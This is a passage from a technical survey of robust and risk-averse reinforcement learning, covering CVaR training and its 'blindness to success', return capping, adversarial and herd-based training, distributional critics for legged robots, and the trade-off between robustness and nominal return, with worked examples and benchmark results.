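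Training with a risk-averse objective protects against random bad outcomes, but it protects against model error only if the designer varies the simulated model between episodes. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, does this by drawing models from an ensemble and updating the policy on the worst percentile of episodes, as *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) summarises. EPOpt protects against model error only to the extent that the ensemble includes models that resemble reality.

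### Blindness to success

Suppose a half-trained robot stays put in 50 of 100 episodes, takes the detour in 30 and the ledge in 20, and falls once. At q = 0.05, the five worst episodes are the fall and four in which it stayed put. The value at risk is 0, so only the fall affects the update, and the robot learns to avoid the ledge. After that, the worst episodes all return 0 and the update is zero. The detours, each worth 4, never influence training, because CVaR rises above 0 only when the robot stays put in fewer than 5% of episodes. The robot therefore continues to stay put in many episodes, although always taking the detour would give a higher CVaR.

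Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, called this "blindness to success" and proved how hard it is to escape. Suppose the worst fraction β of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than q. The chance that training escapes within the next n updates is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − q)²).

With 400 episodes per update, q = 0.05 and β = 0.25, training has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates. It stalls even though no adversary is acting and the policy sometimes succeeds.

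The paper's main example was a maze with a guard. The agent earned 16 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point per step, up to 32. The short route crossed a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard took away 32 points on average. This route had a higher average return than the long route but a lower CVaR at q = 0.05.

At the start of training, the agent reached the goal by the long route in about 10% of episodes. Under the plain CVaR gradient, this share rose to as much as 50% as the agent learned to avoid the guard, but none of the long-route episodes was among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all returned −32, so the gradient was zero, and the agent never learned to prefer the long route.

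### Starting near the average and lowering q

Greenberg and colleagues start training at q = 1 and lower q steadily, reaching the target after 80% of the updates. This way, early updates include successful episodes. It was not enough in the maze, where the agent first learned the short route and had stopped trying the long one by the time q was low enough to discourage the short one.

Their full method, CeSoR, therefore also changes the training conditions, using a sampler that learns which conditions lead to the worst returns and produces them more often. For example, it makes the guard appear more frequently and charge more. The update weights each episode to correct for the altered odds. Exact weights would, on average, cancel the bias toward bad conditions, but the team kept them between 1/5 and 5, which can leave some of that bias in place. The agent learned the long route with both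 the sampler and the gradual lowering of q, but the sampler alone was as blind to success as the plain gradient.

In a second task, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without hitting it. At q = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the other methods. The policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient kept the car too far behind, and its CVaR was worse than that of a policy trained for average return.

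The third task was to rent servers for a website where demand suddenly doubled in about one episode out of 72. The policy trained for average return normally ran four servers and CeSoR's ran five, and both added more when demand rose. The policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient ran eight servers all the time. CeSoR's policy cost 33% less than this one on average and 17% less in the worst 1% of episodes. The plain method's extra caution therefore gave no added protection, and came from poor optimisation rather than from the choice of q.

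CeSoR protects against random variation in the training conditions it samples. It requires a simulator or data-collection process that lets the designer control those conditions.

### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

Lowering q gradually can leave the agent stuck on the policy with the best average if the policy with the best CVaR is very different. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses every episode from the start but counts any return above a cap C as C. The protagonist then maximises E[min(R, C)]. If C equals the value at risk of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises this average also has the highest CVaR. This fits Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, because min(R, C) is C minus the shortfall below C.

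On the ledge with a 5% chance of a push and q = 0.1, the right cap is 4, the detour's return. The capped average is then 4 for the detour, 2.8 for the ledge and 0 for staying put. Even a rare successful detour now scores higher than staying put, so the robot can learn from it. If the cap is too high, the method becomes ordinary training. With a cap of 8, for example, the ledge would average 6.6, more than the detour's 4, so the robot would take the ledge.

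The right cap C isn't known in advance, so the algorithm moves C towards the current policy's value at risk after each update. It also keeps C above a minimum, usually slightly higher than the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Without this minimum, an over-conservative policy could lower the cap until doing nothing scored as well as succeeding.

Mead and colleagues tested a harder version of the guarded maze, in which the agent kept losing points for every step. They ran each method six times at q = 0.05.

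| Method | Found the long route | Took the short route | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst 5% of episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, training with the plain CVaR gradient produced a policy that bet almost nothing. Return capping found a policy that bet more and had a higher CVaR. In a lunar landing task, however, the usual minimum cap did not work reliably, so the team had to set it from a policy already trained for average return. Return capping and CeSoR both guard against chance, but the team did not compare them, so the results do not show which remedy for blindness works better.

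### An adversary with a CVaR budget

Godbout and colleagues train an adversary that has a budget of 1/q per episode and observes the nominal transition probabilities and its remaining budget. They train both the adversary and the protagonist with PPO, updating the adversary twice for each protagonist update.

The 2021 experiments used a grid where the agent started two steps from a lava pit and had to walk around it to a goal. The agent lost 0.035 points per step, gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. An episode lasted at most 40 steps. With probability 0.1, the agent made a random move instead of the one it chose. The experiments tested q at 1, 0.04 and 0.01, which correspond to budgets of 1, 25 and 100.

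If random moves are equally likely in all four directions, the nominal chance of a random move in a particular direction is 2.5%. With a budget of 25, the adversary can raise this to 62.5% once, which uses up the budget if the move happens. With a budget of 100, it can make the move certain and have 2.5 left. The adversary cannot count on regaining budget, because making one move less likely makes another more likely.

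The trained adversary used most of its budget at the start, where the lava was close. In the middle of the walk, far from both the lava and the goal, it often lowered the chance of a random move below 10%. This let it recover some budget to use near the goal, where the path came close to the lava again.

The agent took wider paths around the lava as q fell. At q = 0.04, its paths were closer to the reference solution than those of IQN-CVaR, a method that learns the distribution of returns. At q = 1 and q = 0.01, both methods were slightly too cautious. However, the reference solution came from the approach of Chow and colleagues, whose recursion can fail to find the best policy.

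Some agents only walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out. After five million steps, this happened in 2, 1 and 1 of ten runs with the adversary at the three levels, compared with 4, 2 and 8 for IQN-CVaR. An overly strong adversary cannot explain the two failures at the first level, q = 1, because the adversary can do nothing there. The agent had to find the goal by chance, and some runs probably found it too rarely. The counts exclude agents that gave up on the goal by walking straight into the lava, which lost 1.07 points, less than the 1.4 lost by waiting at a wall.

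Training against this adversary protects the policy from chance in the transitions. If the designer sets the adversary's budget by how wrong the nominal probabilities could be, the training also protects it from model error, except for outcomes that the nominal model gives zero probability.

### Penalising disagreement between value estimates

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a different measure of risk. Each player has ten value estimates, trained on different samples of its experience. During training, the protagonist chooses actions by

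Q(s, a) − λ Var[Q¹(s, a), …, Q¹⁰(s, a)],

while the adversary adds the variance of its own estimates instead of subtracting it. The team set λ to 0.1.

This penalty guards against estimation error. Suppose the robot has crossed the ledge so often that all ten estimates equal the true average of 6.6 and their variance is zero. The robot then takes the ledge. The return itself still has a variance of about 37, because 5% of crossings end in a fall. Subtracting 0.1 times that variance would lower the ledge's score to 2.9, so the robot would take the detour.

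The team tested the method on a simulated racetrack. The protagonist drove for ten steps at a time, then the adversary took full control for one. The protagonist first trained alone for 550,000 steps, because an adversary present from the start kept it from earning any reward. A car that got damaged or stuck received a penalty of 2.5, much larger than the reward for normal driving. The table gives the average best penalty score per episode, so values closer to zero are better.

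| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value network, no disturbance | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random actions, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, both variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

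The variance penalty made little difference against the trained adversary when the car had trained only with random actions. With an adversary in training, adding both the protagonist's variance penalty and the adversary's variance bonus improved the score from −1.0 to −0.1. The bonus encourages the adversary to explore states where its estimates disagree. Because the two terms were added together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

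In the tests, the protagonist chose actions by the plain average of its ten estimates. The penalty therefore affected the finished policy only through the experience gathered during training, and the adversary's wider search for dangerous states may explain much of the gain.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal, 2021) pointed out that this method has no convergence proof. It combined the ensemble variance with an exponential utility, which also responds to random variation in outcomes. Two of the paper's four algorithms have convergence proofs, but the more practical of the two adversarial versions does not.

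### Averaging over the worst adversaries

Dong and colleagues train a group of adversaries, which they call a herd, so that one unrealistic disturbance doesn't dominate training. In each round, they measure the protagonist's return against every adversary and select the k that lower it most. They update these k adversaries, then train the protagonist to maximise its average return against the worst k.

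Suppose one of 20 fixed adversaries creates a gale that pushes the robot 50% of the time, and the others push it 10% of the time. The ledge returns −6 in the gale and 5.2 otherwise, so its average return over the worst k adversaries is 5.2 − 11.2/k. The robot takes the ledge only if k is at least 10. If k is smaller, the single gale lowers the average enough that the robot takes the detour.

If the adversaries learn, averaging over the worst k does not make the exact minimax objective less pessimistic, because every adversary could learn to create the gale and the average would then equal the worst case. Averaging reduces pessimism only if the adversaries remain different, for instance because they converge to different local solutions.

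The 2023 comparison included RARL, which trains against one adversary, and RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries and averages over all of them. Each cell gives the normalised return without disturbance, then the return against an adversary trained to attack the finished policy.

| Robot | No adversary | RARL | RAP | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
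| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

Training against the herd gave the best average score under attack on all three robots. Some of its scores varied widely, including the undisturbed Walker2d score, which had an error of 0.44. In Hopper, updating every adversary instead of only the worst k made the results much worse, so performance depends on which adversaries are updated as well as on the averaging.

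The team repeated the attack with ten random starts, which may be too few to find a policy's weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers that falsified its observations, and found that the training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one policy often produced weak ones against another. If the same is true of attackers that apply forces, the figures measured under attack are probably too high for all four methods.

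A herd of adversaries guards against model error, specifically forces missing from the nominal dynamics. The adversaries are not sampled from the conditions the robot will meet, so k divided by their number is not a probability in deployment, although it resembles a CVaR level.

### Changing the risk level after training

A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean, usually as a list of quantiles. With 20 quantiles, the ledge has one value of −20 and nineteen of 8. Averaging the lowest two gives −6, the CVaR at q = 0.1, and averaging all 20 gives the mean of 6.6. One critic can therefore give a value for any risk level.

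Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, also gave the risk level to the policy as an input. They drew it at random during training, so an operator could later change it while the robot was walking. Besides CVaR, they used the Wang measure, which replaces each cumulative probability τ with

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A positive β gives bad outcomes more weight, and a negative β gives them less. On the ledge with a 5% chance of a push, the detour becomes the better route when β exceeds about 0.58.

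In a simulated obstacle course, a four-legged robot, ANYmal, walked safely down steep stairs on every attempt in the cautious setting, but did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit. In the risk-seeking setting, the same policy usually got the robot over the barrier, but the robot fell on the stairs in most attempts and often crashed in the pit. The real robot also avoided a large step in the cautious setting and attempted it in the risk-seeking one. An operator who finds the robot too cautious can therefore change its behaviour without retraining it.

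The distributional critic did not noticeably reduce performance. At the neutral setting, the policy's average return in simulation was 27.62, compared with 27.86 for ordinary PPO.

Such a setting is hard to interpret as a fraction of whole episodes, because the algorithm applies the risk measure to state values during the episode. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik showing that a related method, which picks the action with the highest CVaR at each step, can miss both the best static and the best nested CVaR policy. Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional methods can suffer from blindness to success.

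A robot can also change its own risk level. Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged Aliengo robot with CVaR at q = 0.5 in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*. They represented danger with large penalties that occurred with probability 0.0001 whenever the robot tilted too far or strained a joint. A 100-point penalty lowers the average reward by 0.01 per step in those states. CVaR at q = 0.5 can at most double that reduction to 0.02, so the rare penalties alone probably added little caution. The real robot crossed difficult terrain, carried moving loads and recovered from strong pushes.

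Shi and colleagues expected the cautious policy to do worse in ordinary conditions, so they proposed switching between it and a neutral one. The robot uses the cautious policy when its predicted returns have a large interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). This range is less sensitive to outliers than the variance, so it can miss a rare disaster. On a ledge with a 5% chance of a push, both percentiles are 8 and the range is zero, so the robot would use the neutral policy and cross.

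Both legged-robot methods guard against chance in the simulated environment, but not against kinds of fall that the simulator never produces.

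## What robustness costs in undisturbed performance

Adversarial training often lowers nominal return, and designers limit the adversary largely to keep that loss small. In some experiments, however, training against an adversary raised nominal return.

### The nominal optimum as a ceiling

Ordinary training searches a set of policies Π, such as all those a particular network can represent, for the one with the highest nominal return:

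N* = max over μ in Π of J(μ, P₀).

Adversarial training searches the same set of policies, so the policy it finds cannot have a nominal return above N*. If that policy has a higher nominal return than one from ordinary training, the ordinary run must have fallen short of N*. The difference may be luck, or the adversary may have helped by pushing the robot into useful states it would not otherwise have explored or by keeping the training from settling on a poor policy.

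This argument applies only if both methods use the same set of policies and the same measure of return. A network with memory can represent more policies than one without, so a robust method that adds memory may outperform the best memoryless policy. Training usually maximises discounted return, whereas tests report the undiscounted sum of rewards, and the best policy by one measure may not be the best by the other.

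Robustness necessarily reduces nominal return only when no policy achieves both the highest nominal return and the highest worst-case return. On the ledge, one route achieves both when the adversary's limit on the chance of a push is below 1/7.

### The formal trade-off

Every policy has a nominal return N and a worst-case return W. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy improves one of these without lowering the other. If the adversary can push with probability up to 0.3, the ledge has N = 8 and W = −0.4, and the detour has N = 4 and W = 4. A robot that takes the ledge with probability x and the detour otherwise has N = 4 + 4x and W = 4 − 4.4x, so raising W by one point lowers N by about 0.9 points.

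Randomising between two policies gives the average of their nominal returns and at least the average of their worst-case returns, because the adversary must use the same disturbance against both. So along the frontier of efficient policies, each further point of worst-case return requires giving up at least as much nominal return as the one before.

Xu and Mannor studied this frontier in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). When only the rewards are uncertain, N is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and W is a minimum of such functions. Linear programming can then find all the efficient policies. When the transitions are uncertain too, the best compromise may depend on the whole history. For example, a push is more likely under the adversary's model than under the nominal one, so decisions after a push should give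 the worst case more weight. Finding the best compromise is then generally intractable.

In linear control, the first small amount of robustness is almost free. In the one-number game, where the controller removes a share k of the error at each step, the nominal cost near its minimum is roughly

1.618 + 3.07(k − 0.618)².

Doubling the change in k therefore quadruples the loss. Raising k from 0.618 to 0.667 lowered the breaking price by 10% and increased the nominal cost by only 0.4%, while raising k to 1 increased the nominal cost by 24%. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses the general problem and relates the size of the loss to properties of the system such as its stability and controllability (how readily inputs can move it). In the ledge example, a robot that must commit to one route can't start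 with a small change and a small loss, because changing routes loses 4 points at once.

### Experiments that found a gain

Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that adversarial training outperformed the baseline even without disturbances. Its average return over 50 policies was higher on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D, but the gap between the two methods' best single policies was smaller.

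| Task | Best ordinary policy | Best adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2D | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On Hopper, adversarial training had a higher average return than ordinary training and varied much less between runs, but its best run was no better. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, even the best of 50 ordinary policies fell about 7% short of adversarial training, so no ordinary run found the nominal optimum. In 2025, Nie and colleagues' TD3 policies, trained without an adversary, earned 9,745 on HalfCheetah, which also suggests that the 2017 baseline was far below the highest achievable return.

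In 2019, Tessler and colleagues found similar gains in most of their tasks and suggested that action robustness acts as "implicit regularization". Regularization usually means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit errors or quirks in its training data. In DDPG, a policy can exploit errors in the critic, and an adversary that alters the policy's actions may make those errors harder to exploit.

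Their tests support this explanation better for the blended adversary than for the probabilistic one. The blended adversary kept most of its gain without disturbed experience. The probabilistic one beat the baseline when the team removed all other exploration noise, which suggests that it improved exploration. QARL's high undisturbed score on the sparse pole-swinging task may have a similar cause.

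### Experiments that found a loss

Both 2019 methods earned less undisturbed return than the stronger TD3 baseline on all four robots that Nie and colleagues tested. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses from training against an adversary that falsifies observations. Minimax training earned 32% less undisturbed return than ordinary policy optimisation on Hopper, over 50% less on Walker2d, 68% less on Ant and 72% less on HalfCheetah.

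These results do not directly contradict those of 2017, because a false observation is a different disturbance from a push. The baselines also differ, and adversarial training can improve on a baseline only if it is well short of the optimum.

The number of runs matters too. Suppose returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 500. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 316, so a gain of 350 points would be weak evidence. With 50 runs per method, as Pinto and colleagues used, the standard error would be 100.

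Tuning can also create an apparent gain. The Hopper search of Tessler and colleagues covered five values of α, four update ratios and three kinds of exploration, or 60 combinations for each robust version. Ordinary DDPG has no α or update ratio, so it had only the three kinds of exploration to tune. If every setting were equally good and each score were an average over five runs with the same spread of 500, the best of 60 scores would exceed the true average by about 520 points, and the best of three by about 190. The robust version would then appear to lead by 330 points from selection alone. This could inflate the Hopper result, but it cannot explain the gains on other robots, where the team reused the Hopper settings without further tuning.

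### Whether the optimal policy is already robust

In one line of theory, robustness to false observations need not reduce undisturbed performance. According to Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that there may be no single policy that is most robust in every state, which suggested that robustness conflicts with ordinary optimality. A 2024 framework called CAR removed the conflict under the assumption that no permitted false observation changes the optimal action.

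Under this assumption, the nominally optimal policy acts the same with or without an attack, so it earns the highest nominal return in both cases. It is also the most robust policy, because any policy that acts on false observations still amounts to some rule for acting in the true states, and no such rule can earn more.

The assumption fails near any point where the best action changes. If a robot should turn after exactly 2 metres and its position sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the adversary can make it turn too early or too late. With continuous actions, the best action may change almost everywhere. In the one-number example, the best correction is −0.618x, so any false reading of x leads to a different correction, and the assumption holds only for the true reading. The loss may still be small where the best action changes only slightly.

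For physical forces, the corresponding assumption would be that one policy is best under every permitted disturbance. On the ledge, this holds when the limit is below 1/7 and fails when it is above. In the one-number game it never holds exactly, because each finite penalty has a different best k. Even where it holds, a force changes the robot's true state, so the worst-case return can still be well below the nominal return. The result for observations therefore does not show that a policy can be made robust to pushes without any loss of return.

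### Conflict in the training process

Li and colleagues accept that the two optima can coincide and attribute the remaining conflict to how policies learn. Gradient methods tend to stop at a stationary policy, one that no small change improves. They proved that in minimax training the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K updates, down to a level that depends on how far the adversary is from its best attack. But a small gradient does not mean a high return. They showed that in a problem with two states and two actions, minimax training can stop at a robust policy with less than half the return of the policy from ordinary training, when both returns are measured from the lowest possible return.

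The BARPO paper's explanation is that the strongest adversary creates many robust but low-return policies where training gets stuck. BARPO adjusts the adversary's strength during training to remove some of these traps, and it consistently outperformed plain minimax training.

The robot experiments alone don't establish this explanation, because the two optima may have differed. The adversary could alter each observation by up to a fixed amount, even if that changed the best action. One result on Hopper does point to poor optimisation. The minimax policy averaged 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under one of the weaker attacks. False observations don't change the robot's dynamics, so the actions they led to would have scored higher without an attack too, although both scores varied by more than 500 points.

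Results from another team support the same conclusion. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) used the same limits on false observations. Each cell below gives the undisturbed return, then the return under the study's strongest attack. The last column shows the constrained policy that did best under attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training (Li and colleagues) | Minimax training (Li and colleagues) | Constrained training (Andam and colleagues) |
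|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,983 / 4,802 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,617 / 1,487 |

The two teams used different training settings and attackers, so small differences between the columns mean little. But on HalfCheetah, a policy can evidently resist strong attacks and still keep almost all of the ordinary return, so most of the 72% loss was avoidable. On Hopper, none of the methods came close to doing both, so the trade-off there may be unavoidable.

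### Training that takes the worst case into account

When two options are equally good in ordinary conditions, a policy may be able to gain robustness by choosing the safer one. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, gives the example of two routes home with the same undisturbed return, one of which passes so close to a bomb that a slight deviation under attack is disastrous.

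Their 2022 method, WocaR, learns each action's worst-case value alongside its ordinary one. For the next state s′, it first calculates A(s′), the set of actions that some permitted false observation could make the policy choose. It then trains a second critic towards

r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′).

The policy learns to choose actions that score well with both critics. A further penalty discourages it from changing its action when an observation is slightly wrong, especially in states where a bad action would do more harm. The method needs no learned attacker or extra episodes. On a walking robot, it earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than an earlier adversarial method, with about half the training samples.

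The penalty is essential. When Andam and colleagues trained WocaR without it, the policy's return on Walker2d was 6,403 undisturbed but only 185 under attack. Adding a penalty of this kind lowered the undisturbed return to 4,800 and raised the return under attack to 4,444. Adding the same penalty to another method, Radial, raised both returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so the penalty does not always reduce undisturbed performance.

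### Nominal return under a worst-case constraint

A designer who can state an acceptable worst case can make it a constraint:

maximise J(μ, P₀) subject to worst-case return of μ ≥ d.

When the chance of a push is limited to 0.3 and d = 2, a robot that is allowed to randomise takes the ledge about 45% of the time and gets a nominal return of 5.8. A robot that must commit to one route takes the detour and gets 4.

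Andam and colleagues solve such problems with a multiplier λ that sets the weight of robustness during training. After each batch of experience,

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (estimated loss under attack − tolerated loss)).

The weight rises while the policy is too fragile and falls once the policy meets the constraint. Earlier methods used a fixed weight, which designers chose by trial and error.

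The exact loss under attack is expensive to measure, so the team replaces it with an upper bound. In the simplest case, the bound is

2 · max|r| / (1 − γ)² × average distance between the attacked and the normal action probabilities.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound multiplies the average distance by 20,000, although the return can't exceed 100. Limiting the loss to 20 points would then require an average distance of no more than 0.001. Enforcing the bound exactly would make the policy far too conservative, so the team rescales the gradients to keep the constraint from overwhelming the return, and leaves out some terms. As a result, the policy can violate the constraint.

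The training tolerance poorly predicted how much return the finished policies lost. One Hopper policy trained with a tolerance of 20% lost 43% under the strongest attack, while a HalfCheetah policy trained with 50% lost only 4%. Some of the mismatch arises because the constraint applies to discounted return. A tighter tolerance did not reliably raise the return under attack either. For one method on HalfCheetah, that return was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%.

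Limiting how much an attack may reduce the return, instead of setting a minimum return, can also stop a robot from attempting its task. In the rockfall example, the detour returns 4 normally and −6 in the worst case. A minimum of −10 rules out the ledge but allows the detour. A rule that an attack may reduce the return by at most 20% rules out both routes, so the robot doesn't move.

### Choosing among several policies in use

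With one policy, the designer must settle the trade-off before deployment. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues, avoids this by training several policies and choosing among them according to the reward they earn. To keep the set small, the method looks for non-dominated policies, those that add something the rest of the set lacks. In the ledge example, the set needs only the ledge and the detour, because staying put is never best.

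In calm conditions, the robot gradually favours the ledge and recovers most of the nominal return that a single minimax policy would give up.

### How current methods compare

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 changed conditions, with five training runs per method and 20 test episodes per run in each condition. Most of the changes were to physical properties such as gravity, body shape and motor strength. Scores run from about 0 for a poor reference policy to 100 for a good one.

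Robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the strongest. A simple trade-off would instead put them behind in mild conditions and ahead in harsh ones. The range of training conditions may explain part of this. On the walking and hopping robots, one of the robust methods, domain randomisation, varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training, the same size as the mildest test changes. The strongest test changes, at 40%, were far outside that range.

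The base algorithms explain another part. The table compares each family of robust methods first with its own base algorithms, where the team had them, and then with the average of all six standard algorithms. Online methods interact with the simulator during training, and offline methods learn from recorded data.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all standard algorithms |
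|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Online, changed environment | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative models | 2.5 | 9.8 |

Most families lose much of their apparent advantage in the fairer comparison. The last two families' gains over their own base algorithms are too small to distinguish from zero.

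Even the matched comparisons are not entirely equal. Two of the three methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original experiments had it. One of these two also had a memory of 100 steps, so its set of possible policies was larger than PPO's.

The benchmark also includes RARL, and the limits on its adversary varied by task. On Hopper, the adversary could push the foot with up to 5 newtons from the start. In a maze and a driving task, the team delayed the adversary's start and sometimes set its force to zero. Even standard RARL therefore needed a schedule and some undisturbed practice in these tasks.

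A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did best. The method with memory, designed to handle false observations, also did best when the disturbance altered the robot's actions. Both this method and the strongest offline method fell below half of their nominal scores under several kinds of change at once.

### Return at each level of disturbance

A single robustness score depends on which disturbances the test includes. In the ledge example, suppose a benchmark averages the return over push probabilities spread evenly from 0 to P. The ledge then averages 8 − 14P and the detour averages 4. With P = 0.1, the ledge scores higher, 6.6 to 4, but with P = 0.5 it scores lower, 1 to 4. Plotting each policy's return against push probability shows the nominal returns of 8 and 4, how quickly the ledge's return falls, and the crossing point at 1/7. A designer can then weight each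 level of disturbance by how often it will occur in use.

The same problem arises when testers combine the results of many attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* compared five policies against 432 attackers. The policy with the best mean and median results failed catastrophically against some attackers, while a lower-ranked policy never did. On Walker2d, the paper's new method did better than an older one when results were averaged over the most harmful 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when the average included a larger share.

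Testers should train new attackers at each strength to measure such a curve properly, but this takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues used about 1,382 processor-hours on the full set of 2,328 attackers for one method on one robot, so five strengths would take almost 7,000. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, a random sample of 56 attacker settings came close to the strongest attack from a full search of 432, so a curve based on fewer attackers may still be useful.

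Return can also leave out other drawbacks. In one test by Chen and colleagues, two robot-arm policies each opened a drawer in 99.6% of attempts under changed conditions, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none. Safety should therefore be plotted separately from return.
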